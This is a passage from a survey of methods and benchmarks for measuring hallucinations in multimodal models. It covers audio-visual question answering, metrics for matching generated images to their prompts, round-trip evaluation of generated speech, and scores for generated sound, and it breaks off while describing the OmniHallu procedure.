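| Is this event visible? | 50% | 61.1% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Is the event happening as the narrator describes it? | 50% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 85.2% |
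| Is it in the past, present or future? | 33% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 53.9% |
| What is happening while the narrator speaks? | 33% | 37.4% | 61.8% | 69.3% |

The false events in the third row combine an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse. If the narrator talks about chopping onions while dough is on the screen, the question could be whether someone is chopping dough.

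Qwen3-Omni recognised most of the words in the narration, so poor speech recognition does not explain its errors. Zhang and colleagues compared its transcripts with Whisper's and found a WER of about 9%. Removing the soundtrack raised its accuracy on the third task from 74.3% to 87.1%, which means the speech itself was causing many of the errors. On the first task, it accepted every matching soundtrack and nearly every mismatched one.

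*PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on these three benchmarks for four open models, with and without a method for reducing such errors. Its AVHBench figures cover only the crossed questions, and its figures for *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* cover only the two groups in which the sound or picture is misleading.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the unmodified models | Accuracy with the method |
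| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* | 68.4–82.4% | 82.4–87.4% |
| AVHBench | 71.1–75.8% | 78.8–82.4% |
| SVHalluc | 50.9–64.7% | 60.4–68.8% |

All of these models beat PandaGPT on AVHBench by a wide margin, but their ranking differs between benchmarks. The unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B comes last on *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* and first on SVHalluc, so a model that does well on misleading noises may still do poorly on misleading speech.

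Sun and colleagues also looked at whether a model gives the same answer when it receives only the sound, only the picture, or both. OmniVinci did so on 1,791 of SVHalluc's questions, but 806 of those answers were wrong, so this kind of consistency is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

### Real evidence, wrongly connected

A model describing a long video can get every sight and sound right and still connect them wrongly. For example, if a woman in green says during a panel discussion that a bridge will open in May, and a man with glasses speaks later, the model might attribute her remark to him. The man and the remark are both in the video, but the model has matched the remark to the wrong speaker.

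*OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models for such errors with 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 long videos, which average 24 minutes. One claim in each pair is true, and the other uses the same evidence but assigns it to the wrong speaker, moment, scene or stream. The model sees one claim at a time, isn't told that the claims are paired, and can answer only "yes" or "no".

The metric is strict-pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and always answering "yes" scores zero. Strict-pair accuracy is more demanding than the two separate scores of Leng and colleagues, because a model could score 75% on both of those while getting only half of the pairs entirely right.

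| Model | Input | Strict-pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | video and sound | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | video and sound | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | video and sound | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | video only | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | video and sound | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | video only | 24.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest of the eleven models and Qwen2.5-VL-3B lowest. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the lowest-scoring model with access to sound, does no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has no access to sound, scores about five points higher than Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so some pairs contain clues in the picture or the wording.

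Some of the errors may come from how the models receive the videos. Models without a limit on video length get 256 frames, which for a 24-minute video is one frame every five or six seconds. If the woman in green is on screen for three seconds while she speaks, the model may receive her words but no frame that shows her.

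## Scoring generated images

When a model makes a picture from a prompt, a scorer can compare the two in either direction.

### Two directions of comparison

A scorer can check whether the picture contains each thing the prompt requests, or whether the prompt called for each thing in the picture. If the prompt asks for a dog and a cat on a red sofa, the first check reveals a missing cat, and the second reveals an added parrot.

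Only checking what the picture shows against the prompt tests directly for unsupported content. Checking what the prompt requests against the picture catches some of it indirectly, when something wrong has replaced something requested. For example, if the prompt requests a red sofa and the picture shows a blue one, the answer to "Is the sofa red?" is no.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" both for leaving out requested content and for adding unrequested content. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it only when an image contradicts or omits an explicit requirement, such as a cat that the prompt asked for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) applies it only to what the model adds, such as a parrot that the prompt didn't mention. A model that follows prompts closely but tends to add extra details could do well by the first definition and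 badly by the second.

### From prompt to picture

Most published scores go from prompt to picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, do this by turning the prompt into a quiz:

1. GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt, such as objects, colours, numbers and activities.
2. For each element, it writes one question with the answer "yes" and one with the element itself as the answer.
3. A text-only model answers the questions from the prompt, and the method drops those on which it disagrees with GPT-3.
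4. A vision model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match.

The prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" has six elements and therefore yields twelve questions, including "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" The unfiltered list also includes "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the right answer and once with "ocean", so the filter is necessary.

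TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Its approach comes from methods for checking text summaries, and Hu and colleagues describe it as treating the prompt as a summary of the image. A summary can leave things out, so on this view it is not an error for the image to include something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a parasol on a beach.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found that such questions often overlap, ask about two facts at once or ask about something that isn't there. In their method, each question covers one fact, and the vision model skips any question that depends on one already answered "no". The table applies the method to the wet dog, using made-up questions and two made-up pictures, one of a dry dog under a parasol and the other of a wet seal.

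| Question | Depends on | Dry dog, parasol | Wet seal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is there a dog? | – | yes | no |
| 2. Is there a beach? | – | yes | yes |
| 3. Is there an ocean? | – | yes | yes |
| 4. Is the dog wet? | 1 | no | skipped |
| 5. Is the dog standing? | 1 | yes | skipped |
| 6. Is the dog on the beach? | 1, 2 | yes | skipped |
| 7. Is the dog next to the ocean? | 1, 3 | yes | skipped |

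The picture of the dry dog scores 6/7, or 86%, with or without the parasol. The picture of the seal scores 2/7, or 29%, if skipped questions count as failures. Without skipping, the vision model might answer "yes" to questions 4 to 7, which are true of the seal, and its picture would also score 86% despite containing no dog.

On 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of the questions from this method covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA. Cho and colleagues also require the questions to cover only what is in the prompt, which rules out any question about the parasol.

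Splitting a prompt can lose track of who does what. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, gave the scene-graph method a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily. One of the resulting questions was "is the someone happy?" Their own score, VQAScore, keeps the prompt whole and uses the probability that a vision model answers "yes":

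VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'?")

VQAScore suits prompts such as "the moon is over the cow", where the same words in another order describe a different picture. The score is a model's confidence, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the picture matches 70% of the prompt's claims. It also does not show what is wrong with the picture.

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested these approaches with the same recent vision model, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns give rank correlations with human ratings on three benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on captions with a negation.

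| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Separate questions, scored by P("yes") | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 19% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 85% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 87% |

The low figures for negation have a simple cause. For "a street with no cars", a program may write the question "Are there cars?" and still expect "yes", so it penalises the correct picture. DEPICT asks each question twice, once with the picture and once with only the prompt, and rewards agreement. If p is the probability of "yes" from the picture and q the probability from the prompt, and "no" gets the rest, then:

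agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

For an empty street, p and q might both be 0.05, which gives an agreement of about 0.91. The older rule would have given 0.05. This change alone raised accuracy on negation from 19% to 88% with the same questions. DEPICT then averages the result with VQAScore, which slightly lowers accuracy but improves the correlation with human ratings.

DEPICT also gives less weight to questions that the prompt doesn't settle, so "Is the street wet?" would count for almost nothing. The method can therefore catch an added car when the prompt excludes cars, but it would still miss an added parrot because it has no question about one.

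### Which additions count

Kasaei and Rohban sort image content that the prompt neither states nor implies into objects, attributes and relations. For example, a request for a bowl of apples may also produce oranges (an object), "a doctor" may consistently be drawn as a man in a white coat (attributes), and "a man and a dog" may be drawn as a man walking the dog on a leash (a relation). The paper is a short position statement and offers no metric or data.

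The main objection, as with the strict definition, is that a picture has to fill in details, so nearly every picture would count as hallucinated and the score couldn't distinguish good models from bad ones. Kasaei and Rohban concede that the added relations are "not errors per se".

A usable score therefore needs a narrower rule. The table tries four rules on possible additions to a picture of "a bowl of apples".

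| Addition | Not in the prompt | Ruled out by the prompt | Unusual in such a scene | Conflicts with known facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A table under the bowl | counts | no | no | no |
| Oranges among the apples | counts | arguable | no | no |
| A parrot on the rim | counts | no | counts | no |
| A hand with six fingers | counts | no | counts | usually |

Counting only what the prompt rules out is closest to the loose definition of hallucination and is the easiest rule to defend for ordinary illustrations. But it doesn't count the parrot, and people would disagree about the oranges. Counting anything unusual would include the parrot, but someone has to decide what is usual.

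Another option is to judge many pictures at once. If a prompt doesn't specify a doctor's gender, a single picture of a male doctor is reasonable, but a hundred out of a hundred suggests a bias. This approach fits the examples from Kasaei and Rohban, which mostly concern what a model does "consistently" or "always". However, it measures the model's overall tendencies and can't show whether a particular picture contains a hallucination.

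The strict rule makes sense where viewers treat every detail as a record of something real, as with a reconstructed medical scan or an enhanced evidence photo.

### Factual errors

A generated image can match its prompt and still be factually wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a laser beam that passes through glass without bending.

*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) introduces I-HallA, a metric for such errors. It uses 200 prompts based on science and history textbooks. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote five multiple-choice questions about facts that the picture should show, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule, and people revised them. GPT-4o then answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. A stricter version gives a picture credit only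 if all five answers are correct.

| Pictures | Science | History | Science, all five | History, all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Real reference images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The real images in the last row came mostly from the textbooks, yet nearly half of them fail the stricter test. The errors must come from the questions or from GPT-4o's reading of the images, so it is better to compare a generator's score of 0.66 with the real images' 0.86 than with 1.

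I-HallA scores had a correlation of 0.95 with human scores, but this was measured on only 10 images. The 53 participants answered the same questions about those images as GPT-4o, so the correlation shows that GPT-4o answered them much as people did, but doesn't measure whether the questions covered the right facts.

I-HallA also fixes its questions in advance, so it still checks the picture against the prompt, with a longer list of requirements. If a diagram has the right number of atoms but also an invented label that no question mentions, I-HallA misses the label. The test has also become easier because, according to *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025), the strongest image models have already learned most of the facts it covers.

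### Mentioned but not meant to appear

Some prompts name a thing that should stay out of the picture. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, call it over-realization when a model shows such a thing in a way the prompt doesn't call for. Their benchmark, OverReal, covers four situations:

| Situation | Prompt | Over-realization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | a bathroom with no horse in it | a horse appears |
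| Mental state | Maya believes there is a tiger at the ridge | a real tiger appears |
| Comparison | a vest as green as a cucumber | a cucumber appears |
| Viewpoint | a whiteboard with "Good luck!" on its hidden side | the words face the viewer |

For the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", a picture of a coach with a tiger's head is disruptive because the scene no longer makes sense. A tiger on the team's emblem is silent because it fits the scene, though it appears only because the prompt mentioned a tiger. The over-realization rate counts both. A picture is correct if it leaves the tiger out or shows it in a form that nobody would take literally, such as a shape looming behind the coach on a poster.

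Eight generators made pictures for 698 prompts, with these over-realization rates:

| Generator | Negation | Mental state | Comparison | Viewpoint | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 53% | 32% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 61% | 51% | 69% | 43% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 56% | 41% | 95% | 49% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 73% | 39% | 75% | 53% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 34% | 87% | 40% | 78% | 54% |
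| OmniGen2 | 51% | 86% | 45% | 81% | 61% |
| SD3.5-Large | 64% | 84% | 61% | 76% | 68% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 89% | 62% | 89% | 73% |

Readers who think the emblem is harmless can count only disruptive cases, which lowers the rates for comparisons to 7–28% but leaves those for viewpoint at 54–78%. Coincidence explains little of this, because when the researchers replaced the critical word with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of pictures for any generator and situation.

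The prompts exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose most of them because they produced failures. They built the 200 negation prompts from templates, but wrote the other 498 by hand and kept a prompt only if Gemini over-realized it in at least one of three pictures. Nano Banana is a Gemini model, so the selection may have been especially unfair to it.

A second set of 397 prompts from real users, chosen only by their wording, avoids this problem. Over-realization was still common, at 60% for negation, 51% for mental states, 28% for comparisons and 80% for viewpoint. Compared with the template prompts, Nano Banana's rate for viewpoint fell from 95% to 77%, the largest drop of any generator. GPT-Image's rate for negation rose from 2% to 28%, so the template prompts had made negation look nearly solved. But in a random sample of 10,000 user prompts, only 2% described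 one of the four situations.

Claude Opus 5 labelled the pictures by answering yes/no questions about each one. Its chance-corrected agreement with people on whether a picture was over-realized was 0.70, close to the 0.75 between two people. Agreement was lowest on mental states, at 0.53, but two people agreed no better there (0.49). The model fell furthest short of people on viewpoint, where its agreement with them was 0.60 and agreement between two people was 0.79.

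Common alignment metrics often give over-realized pictures higher scores than correct ones. Huang and colleagues took pairs of pictures that the same generator had made from the same prompt, one over-realized and one correct. CLIPScore and two metrics trained on human preferences each gave the over-realized picture the higher score in about two thirds of the pairs. VQAScore scored the correct picture higher in 95% of the negation pairs, but it scored the over-realized one higher in 67% of the pairs for mental states and 75% for comparisons. Claude Opus 5, asked for an overall rating, rated the correct picture higher in 88% of all pairs, though it had also judged which pictures were correct. Metrics that split the prompt into questions have the same weakness in principle, because they count "yes" as the correct answer to a question such as "Is there a tiger?"

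Image generators treat a mention of an object much like a request for it. In three open models, the word for an unwanted object received 83–90% as much attention (the weight a model gives each word while drawing) as it did when the prompt requested the object. Rewriting the prompt helped mainly when the rewriter dropped the word, and stating explicitly that the object should be absent helped much less.

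### Unexpected details

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) argue in *Culture in Action* that scores for cultural scenes need to penalise additions. Their example is an Indonesian children's version of rock-paper-scissors with hand signs for an elephant, an ant and a man. An image model asked for a picture of this game added real elephants, and CLIPScore rated that picture higher than a more accurate one.

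Their method compares in both directions, using a list of expected details in place of the bare prompt. For each of 576 activities in 16 countries, language models list details that a picture could show, such as clothing, objects and how people are arranged. A vision model then lists what the picture does show, and a program matches the two lists by similarity of meaning. This gives three scores:

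- Alignment = expected details found in the picture / all expected details
- Hallucination = details in the picture that match nothing expected / all details in the picture
- Exaggeration = how much more strongly the picture shows a stereotype than real photos do

The overall score is the average of alignment, (1 − hallucination) and (1 − exaggeration). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on European and US scenes, it is (0.40 + 0.54 + 0.90)/3, or 0.61.

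Hallucination rates were between 46% and 63% for every model, in both richer and poorer countries. These rates probably overstate how much of the pictures is wrong, because an ordinary window or chair counts as hallucinated if it isn't on the list. They are useful for comparing models, but not for measuring how often a model invents content.

People from the countries concerned rated how well the pictures showed each activity. The table shows rank correlations with those ratings when each of two vision models extracted the details.

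| Score | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vision model's own rating | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Alignment only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Alignment and hallucination | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| All three | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Measuring added content improved agreement with people, but most of the gain came from the list of expected details. Adding the hallucination score made no difference with Qwen2.5-VL. When GPT-4o was asked directly for a rating, without the list, its ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with people's, compared with 0.58 between two people.

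### Wrong numbers of things

A narrower test doesn't require deciding what a prompt allows. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on pictures that all obey a counting rule, then counted violations in the output. In one set, every training picture shows a hand with five fingers, so a clear generated picture of a six-fingered hand is a hallucination. One program removes hands too malformed to count, and another counts the fingertips on the rest.

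Between 11% and 16% of the generated hands had the wrong number of fingers, depending on which method the model used to turn random noise into a picture. The table shows the results for one method as it took more steps. The last column is calculated from the two before it, and lower is better throughout.

| Steps | FID | Malformed hands | Wrong number, all pictures | Wrong number, countable hands |
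| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 29.9 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 26.4 | 12.5% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 25.2 | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps make counting errors worse. The last column suggests that, at least for this method, errors rose because more hands were clear enough to count. With more steps, fewer hands were malformed, and the share of countable hands with the wrong number of fingers barely changed.

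FID improved throughout, even though counting did not. The mismatch was greater when the researchers trained a model to draw an outline mask of the hand along with the picture. At 100 steps, this lowered the share of all pictures with the wrong number of fingers from 14.6% to 10.5% and the share with malformed hands from 10.6% to 2.3%. But FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7, so a developer choosing between the two models by FID would have picked the one that drew worse hands.

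The counting rule is unusually clear, but it works only when there is a correct number, such as the five fingers a hand normally has. It can't be applied to "a bowl of apples", which doesn't specify how many apples there should be.

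## Scoring generated speech and sound

When a model reads a text aloud, the text determines every word it should say, so a scorer can count repeated, skipped and invented words. Speech researchers usually call all three hallucinations, although a skipped word is strictly an omission.

### Transcribe and compare

The usual procedure, called a round trip, has three steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated clip.
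2. A program removes differences in capitals and punctuation, then lines the transcript up with the original text.
3. The program counts the differences and calculates the word error rate.

Here the recogniser is the verifier, not the system under test. Suppose the speech model is given the text "Take one tablet at night". If the clip says "Take one tablet tablet at night with milk", it has three insertions against five words of text, a word error rate of 60%. If the clip is perfect but the recogniser writes "nine" for "night", the rate is 20%, and the recogniser's error is counted against the speech model.

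Running the recogniser on human recordings of the same sentences can show how much of the rate comes from the recogniser itself. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) did this with a recogniser called OWSM in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*. On audiobook sentences, it missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words). On a second set with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of very rare words, though there were only 60 of them.

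The researchers then had two more recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, check every word. A word counted as the speech model's error only if at least one recogniser heard it in the human recording and none heard it in any of the synthetic versions. They compared this with a simpler fix, which ignores every word that OWSM misses in human speech. Four of their words show the difference:

| Word | Who hears it in the human recording | Whisper / wav2vec / OWSM on synthetic speech | OWSM alone | Simpler fix | All three |
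| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoebe | all three | fuby / pube / fuby | error | error | error |
| Tessa | all three | Tessa / Tessa / tess | error | error | correct |
| stile | Whisper, wav2vec | stile / stile / style | error | ignored | correct |
| Veolan | Whisper | violan / violan / tullyviolen | error | ignored | error |

Using all three recognisers lowered the measured error rate on very rare audiobook words from 10.1% to 3.4% for one speech model and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another. Some of that drop is automatic, because an error now counts only if it appears in three times as many transcripts. Nearly half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants such as "Bessy" and "Bessie", but nobody has yet listened to the clips to check. The simpler fix did badly because it ignores the words that speech models most often get wrong. The other two recognisers found speech-model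 errors on 4–6% of the words it ignores and on only 0.2–0.3% of the rest.

A recogniser can also hide a misreading by transcribing the correct form instead of what was spoken. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, studied Chinese news read by speech models. One voice read the snooker score 13-11 as a range and the aircraft name Il-76 as "Il minus 76", yet the transcripts looked right. Among 110 high-risk cases, listeners confirmed 55 misreadings, and in 46 of them at least one recogniser wrote the correct form. The researchers picked cases where they suspected this would happen, so the proportion is not typical. When they transcribed the misread phrase alone, 18 of the 46 errors became visible, which suggests that the recogniser had used the rest of the sentence to infer the correct form.

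Scores depend heavily on the choice of recogniser. On 97 clips with hidden errors from two speech models, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form in 40 and Paraformer in 2. Recognisers can also add words that were not in the audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that every OpenAI version of Whisper it tested produced text for all 4,421 clips that contained no speech. If a generated clip trails off into silence, some of the invented words attributed to the speech model may come from Whisper.

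Many speech systems also generate several candidates and keep the one that a recogniser transcribes best. Yu and Kang (2026) found in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment* that this selection looks considerably more successful when the recogniser used for scoring comes from the same family as the one used for selection. A result is more reliable if it holds under several unrelated recognisers.

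### Two cheaper detectors

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested Qwen3-TTS and three other voice-cloning models, and flagged hallucinations from timing alone. If d is the length of the synthetic clip, n the number of words in the text and d_ref the length of a human recording of it, the rule flags a clip when

d / n > 1 second, or d / d_ref > 1.5

If a person reads a 12-word sentence in 5 seconds, the synthetic version is flagged when it runs past 7.5 seconds, or 1.5 times as long. Clips that loop, stall or add sentences tend to run long, but clips that skip half the text or swap a word for another of similar length pass. On very short texts, a little silence is enough to cause a false alarm. If a person says "Yes, sir" in 0.8 seconds, a 1.3-second clip is flagged.

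Two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips:

| | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 97 | 100 |

In the audit, the rule caught 54 of the 57 clips with hallucinations, a recall of 94.7%, with 54% precision and an F1 of 68.8%. The recall figure is misleading because half of the audited clips were flagged, while the rule flags far fewer in practice. It flagged 4.1% of clips from Qwen3-TTS in its default mode. In 1,000 such clips, it would flag 41, about 22 of them correctly. If 3% of the other 959 clips also contain hallucinations, the rule would miss about 29, and its recall would be only about 43%.

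Baroudi and colleagues conclude that flagged rates overstate the true rate, but by the same arithmetic this holds for XTTS-v2 and not for Qwen3-TTS. The estimated true rate for XTTS-v2 is about 12.4%, compared with 18.5% flagged, while for Qwen3-TTS it is about 5.1%, compared with 4.1% flagged. These estimates are rough because the audit found only three misses, but they show that low precision doesn't always inflate the rate. Qwen3-TTS still has the lower rate, but the ratio between the two models falls from 4.5 to about 2.4.

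The researchers also argue that comparisons between systems stay valid because the same rule applies to all of them. That holds only if the rule errs equally on each system. A model that speaks slowly would be wrongly flagged more often, and one that mostly skips words would rarely be flagged.

Forced alignment does use the words. The program receives the text and the clip and finds where in the audio each word fits best, so a word that fits nowhere is suspect. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, built a detector of this kind to test a training method for speech models. On 160 clips that people had checked without seeing the detector's output, it had about 95% recall and 49% precision. About half of the clips it flagged were therefore fine, and a rare word was often the cause of the false alarm. The recall is probably overstated here too, because the published figures imply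 that the detector flagged nearly half of the checked clips, compared with 11–30% of the full test set.

The comparison between systems is more reliable than the rates themselves. On 706 sentences, the detector flagged 15.0% of clips from a model trained with an ordinary method and 11.3% with AlignDPO. The significance test used only the sentences on which the verdicts differed: 76 flagged for the ordinary model alone and 50 for AlignDPO alone. A rare name that causes a false alarm for both models therefore doesn't affect the test. Such false alarms do affect the relative reduction. If 6% of sentences caused a false alarm whichever model read them, the real rates would be 9.0% and 5.3%, still 3.7 points apart, but the relative reduction would be 41% instead of 25%.

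Human listeners ranked the systems in the same order, finding hallucinations in 24 of about 53 clips from the model both methods started from, 10 from the ordinary method and 5 from AlignDPO. But on 500 harder texts, such as tongue twisters and phone numbers, the detector flagged about 67% of clips from every system, so its results no longer distinguished them.

### Fluent gibberish

Developers often report a naturalness score, which comes from a model trained to predict how listeners would rate a clip. The text is not an input to this model, so clear, lifelike speech scores well whatever the words are.

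de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025), in *Are These Even Words?*, tested this with a speech generator that received a voice to imitate but nothing to say. It produced clean, speech-like nonsense. Two naturalness scores, DistillMOS and UTMOSv2, could not distinguish the nonsense from recordings of real talks.

As an alternative, the researchers measured how surprising a clip is to a language model:

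surprise = −(1/T) × [log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | everything before it)]

Here x_1 to x_T are either small units of sound or the words of a transcript. Ten people transcribed 125 clips of speech that models had generated from silent video of moving lips. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the word error rate of their transcripts.

| Score | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
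| DistillMOS | 0.01 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.15 |
| Surprise to TWIST, a language model for speech | 0.58 |
| Surprise to GPT-2, transcript by Parakeet | 0.50 |
| Surprise to GPT-2, transcript by QuartzNet | 0.59 |

QuartzNet is a weaker recogniser than Parakeet, and that seems to help, because Parakeet tends to turn unclear speech into coherent text. DistillMOS, a naturalness score, had a correlation of 0.77 with errors in the speech sounds when the problem was background noise, but it fails when the invented speech is clean.

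Low surprise shows only that speech is plausible. "Take two tablets at night" is no more surprising than "Take one tablet at night". The measure therefore best suits tasks such as lip reading, which have no text to compare the speech with.

### Spoken answers

When a model answers questions aloud, its speech may differ from the text it generated, or the text itself may be unsupported. *SpokenUS* (2026) reports word error rates of 10.5% to 15.7% between text and speech for several models that handle both, including any errors made by the speech recogniser. Comparing a transcript of the speech with the model's text can't detect unsupported claims. If a timetable gives the last train as 10:40 and the model writes and clearly says "11:40", the transcript and text will match. Finding the error requires checking the transcribed answer against the timetable.

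*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) studied whether software can detect false content in speech, using altered news articles rather than models' own answers. Language models rewrote articles in English, Russian and Kazakh to include fabrications, contradictions or subtle distortions. Speech models read the original and altered versions aloud, and speech recognisers transcribed the recordings. This gave 12,013 items, each as text, audio and transcript. The detectors had no access to the source articles, so they had to classify each item as altered or unaltered from its content alone.

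mDeBERTa, the most consistent of the trained text classifiers, had a macro F1 of 0.84–0.89 on the written articles and 0.83–0.87 on transcripts, even though the Kazakh transcripts had a word error rate of 34%. Another classifier scored as low as 0.52 on transcripts. Of five audio-language models without special training, only Gemma-3n did better on transcripts than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Results from direct audio are inconclusive because some models may have received only the beginning of each recording.

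The classifiers could have scored highly by recognising machine-written prose rather than detecting falsehoods, because a language model wrote every altered article and a person wrote every original. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite true Russian articles without changing any facts, and collected false stories written by people. The table shows how often each classifier flagged an item as altered.

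| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, written by people | 35% | 22% |
| True, rewritten by a language model | 100% | 59% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96% |
| False, written by a language model | 99% | 89% |

Both classifiers respond to more than machine style, since they flag false human stories far more often than true ones. Some of that difference may be due to tone, because the false stories came from different outlets. But an assistant's spoken answers are all machine-written, so ReMBERT would probably flag nearly every one. A detector without the source can't determine whether the source supports a claim, so these results can't replace checking claims against the source.

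### Sounds made from a prompt

A prompt such as "a dog barks, then a door slams" specifies which sounds occur, in what order and from what source. The standard score, CLAPScore, is the audio counterpart of CLIPScore, and it is a poor guide to whether a clip matches its prompt. *Human-CLAP* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.28 between CLAPScore and human ratings on 2,405 audio-text pairs. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) took captions of real music and swapped a property between two instruments, such as which one sounds distorted. They concluded that the score treats a caption almost as an unordered bag of words.

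Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*, apply the idea behind VQAScore to sound. An audio-language model hears the clip and answers whether it contains the events described in the prompt:

AQAScore = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The rank correlation with one set of human ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the best version of CLAPScore. The order and source of sounds remain difficult to judge. In a test with pairs of similar clips and captions, the model had to match them correctly in both directions. It did so for 46% of items that differed in the order of events and 25% of those that differed in who or what made a sound, such as a laughing baby and a crying woman versus a crying baby and a laughing woman. Standard versions of CLAPScore got at most 4.5% and 11%, respectively.

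A more detailed method checks each sound event separately. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to judge whether each requested sound is present and, if all are, what order they come in. A clip passes if every sound is present and in the right order. Scoring systems by pass rate can reverse their ranking by CLAPScore. EzAudio had the highest CLAPScore of seven systems, but only 52% of its clips passed, compared with 71% for the paper's own system.

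The main weakness of this method is the judge, which makes more errors as the number of events grows. Tested on recordings joined end to end, it identified every event and the full order correctly for 89% of clips with two events, 78% with three and 58% with four. A flawless generator might therefore pass only about 58% of the time on four-event prompts. The best real system passed 18% of the time, so most of its failures are probably its own rather than the judge's. On 150 generated clips, the judge's decisions matched people's for 90% of individual events. The researchers trained their system on decisions from a smaller model of the same family as the judge, which may inflate its score, although listeners also rated its clips as more relevant than those of the model it started from.

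These methods check only for requested sounds, so they miss unrequested music behind the barking dog, just as prompt-based picture scores miss an unrequested parrot. *AudioX-Turbo* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model first lists the sounds in a clip without seeing the prompt, so the prompt can't lead it to report a dog that isn't there. The list could reveal unrequested sounds, but the rule for sound categories requires only that every requested category appears.

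*Detecting and Mitigating Insertion Hallucination in Video-to-Audio Generation* (2025) does count additions, for models that make a soundtrack for a silent video. These models tend to add speech or music when the picture gives them little to go on. There are two figures:

- IH@vid = clips with any invented sound / all clips
- IH@dur = the average, over all clips, of seconds of invented sound / length of the clip

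If one of two ten-second clips contains four seconds of invented speech, IH@vid is 50% and IH@dur is 20%. IH@vid corresponds to the response-level rate, and IH@dur corresponds to the average per-response rate, with seconds in place of claims. A scorer still needs a rule for off-screen sounds, since a voice in a street scene may be a reasonable guess even when nobody in view is talking.

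## One procedure for six tasks: OmniHallu

OmniHallu, the detection method by Yang and colleagues, is the fullest attempt so far at one score across modalities. It applies the same procedure to images, video and audio, both when a model describes them and when it generates them. It extends UniHD's claim checking, which covers only images, and comes with a benchmark that labels claims the same way for all six tasks.

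### From text to verdict

The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 splits a text into claims. In a comprehension task, the text is the model's caption. In a generation task, it is the user's prompt.
2. Models suited to the medium, which Yang and colleagues call experts, check each claim against the image, video or recording.
3. A majority vote summarises the experts' verdicts, with equal weight for each expert.
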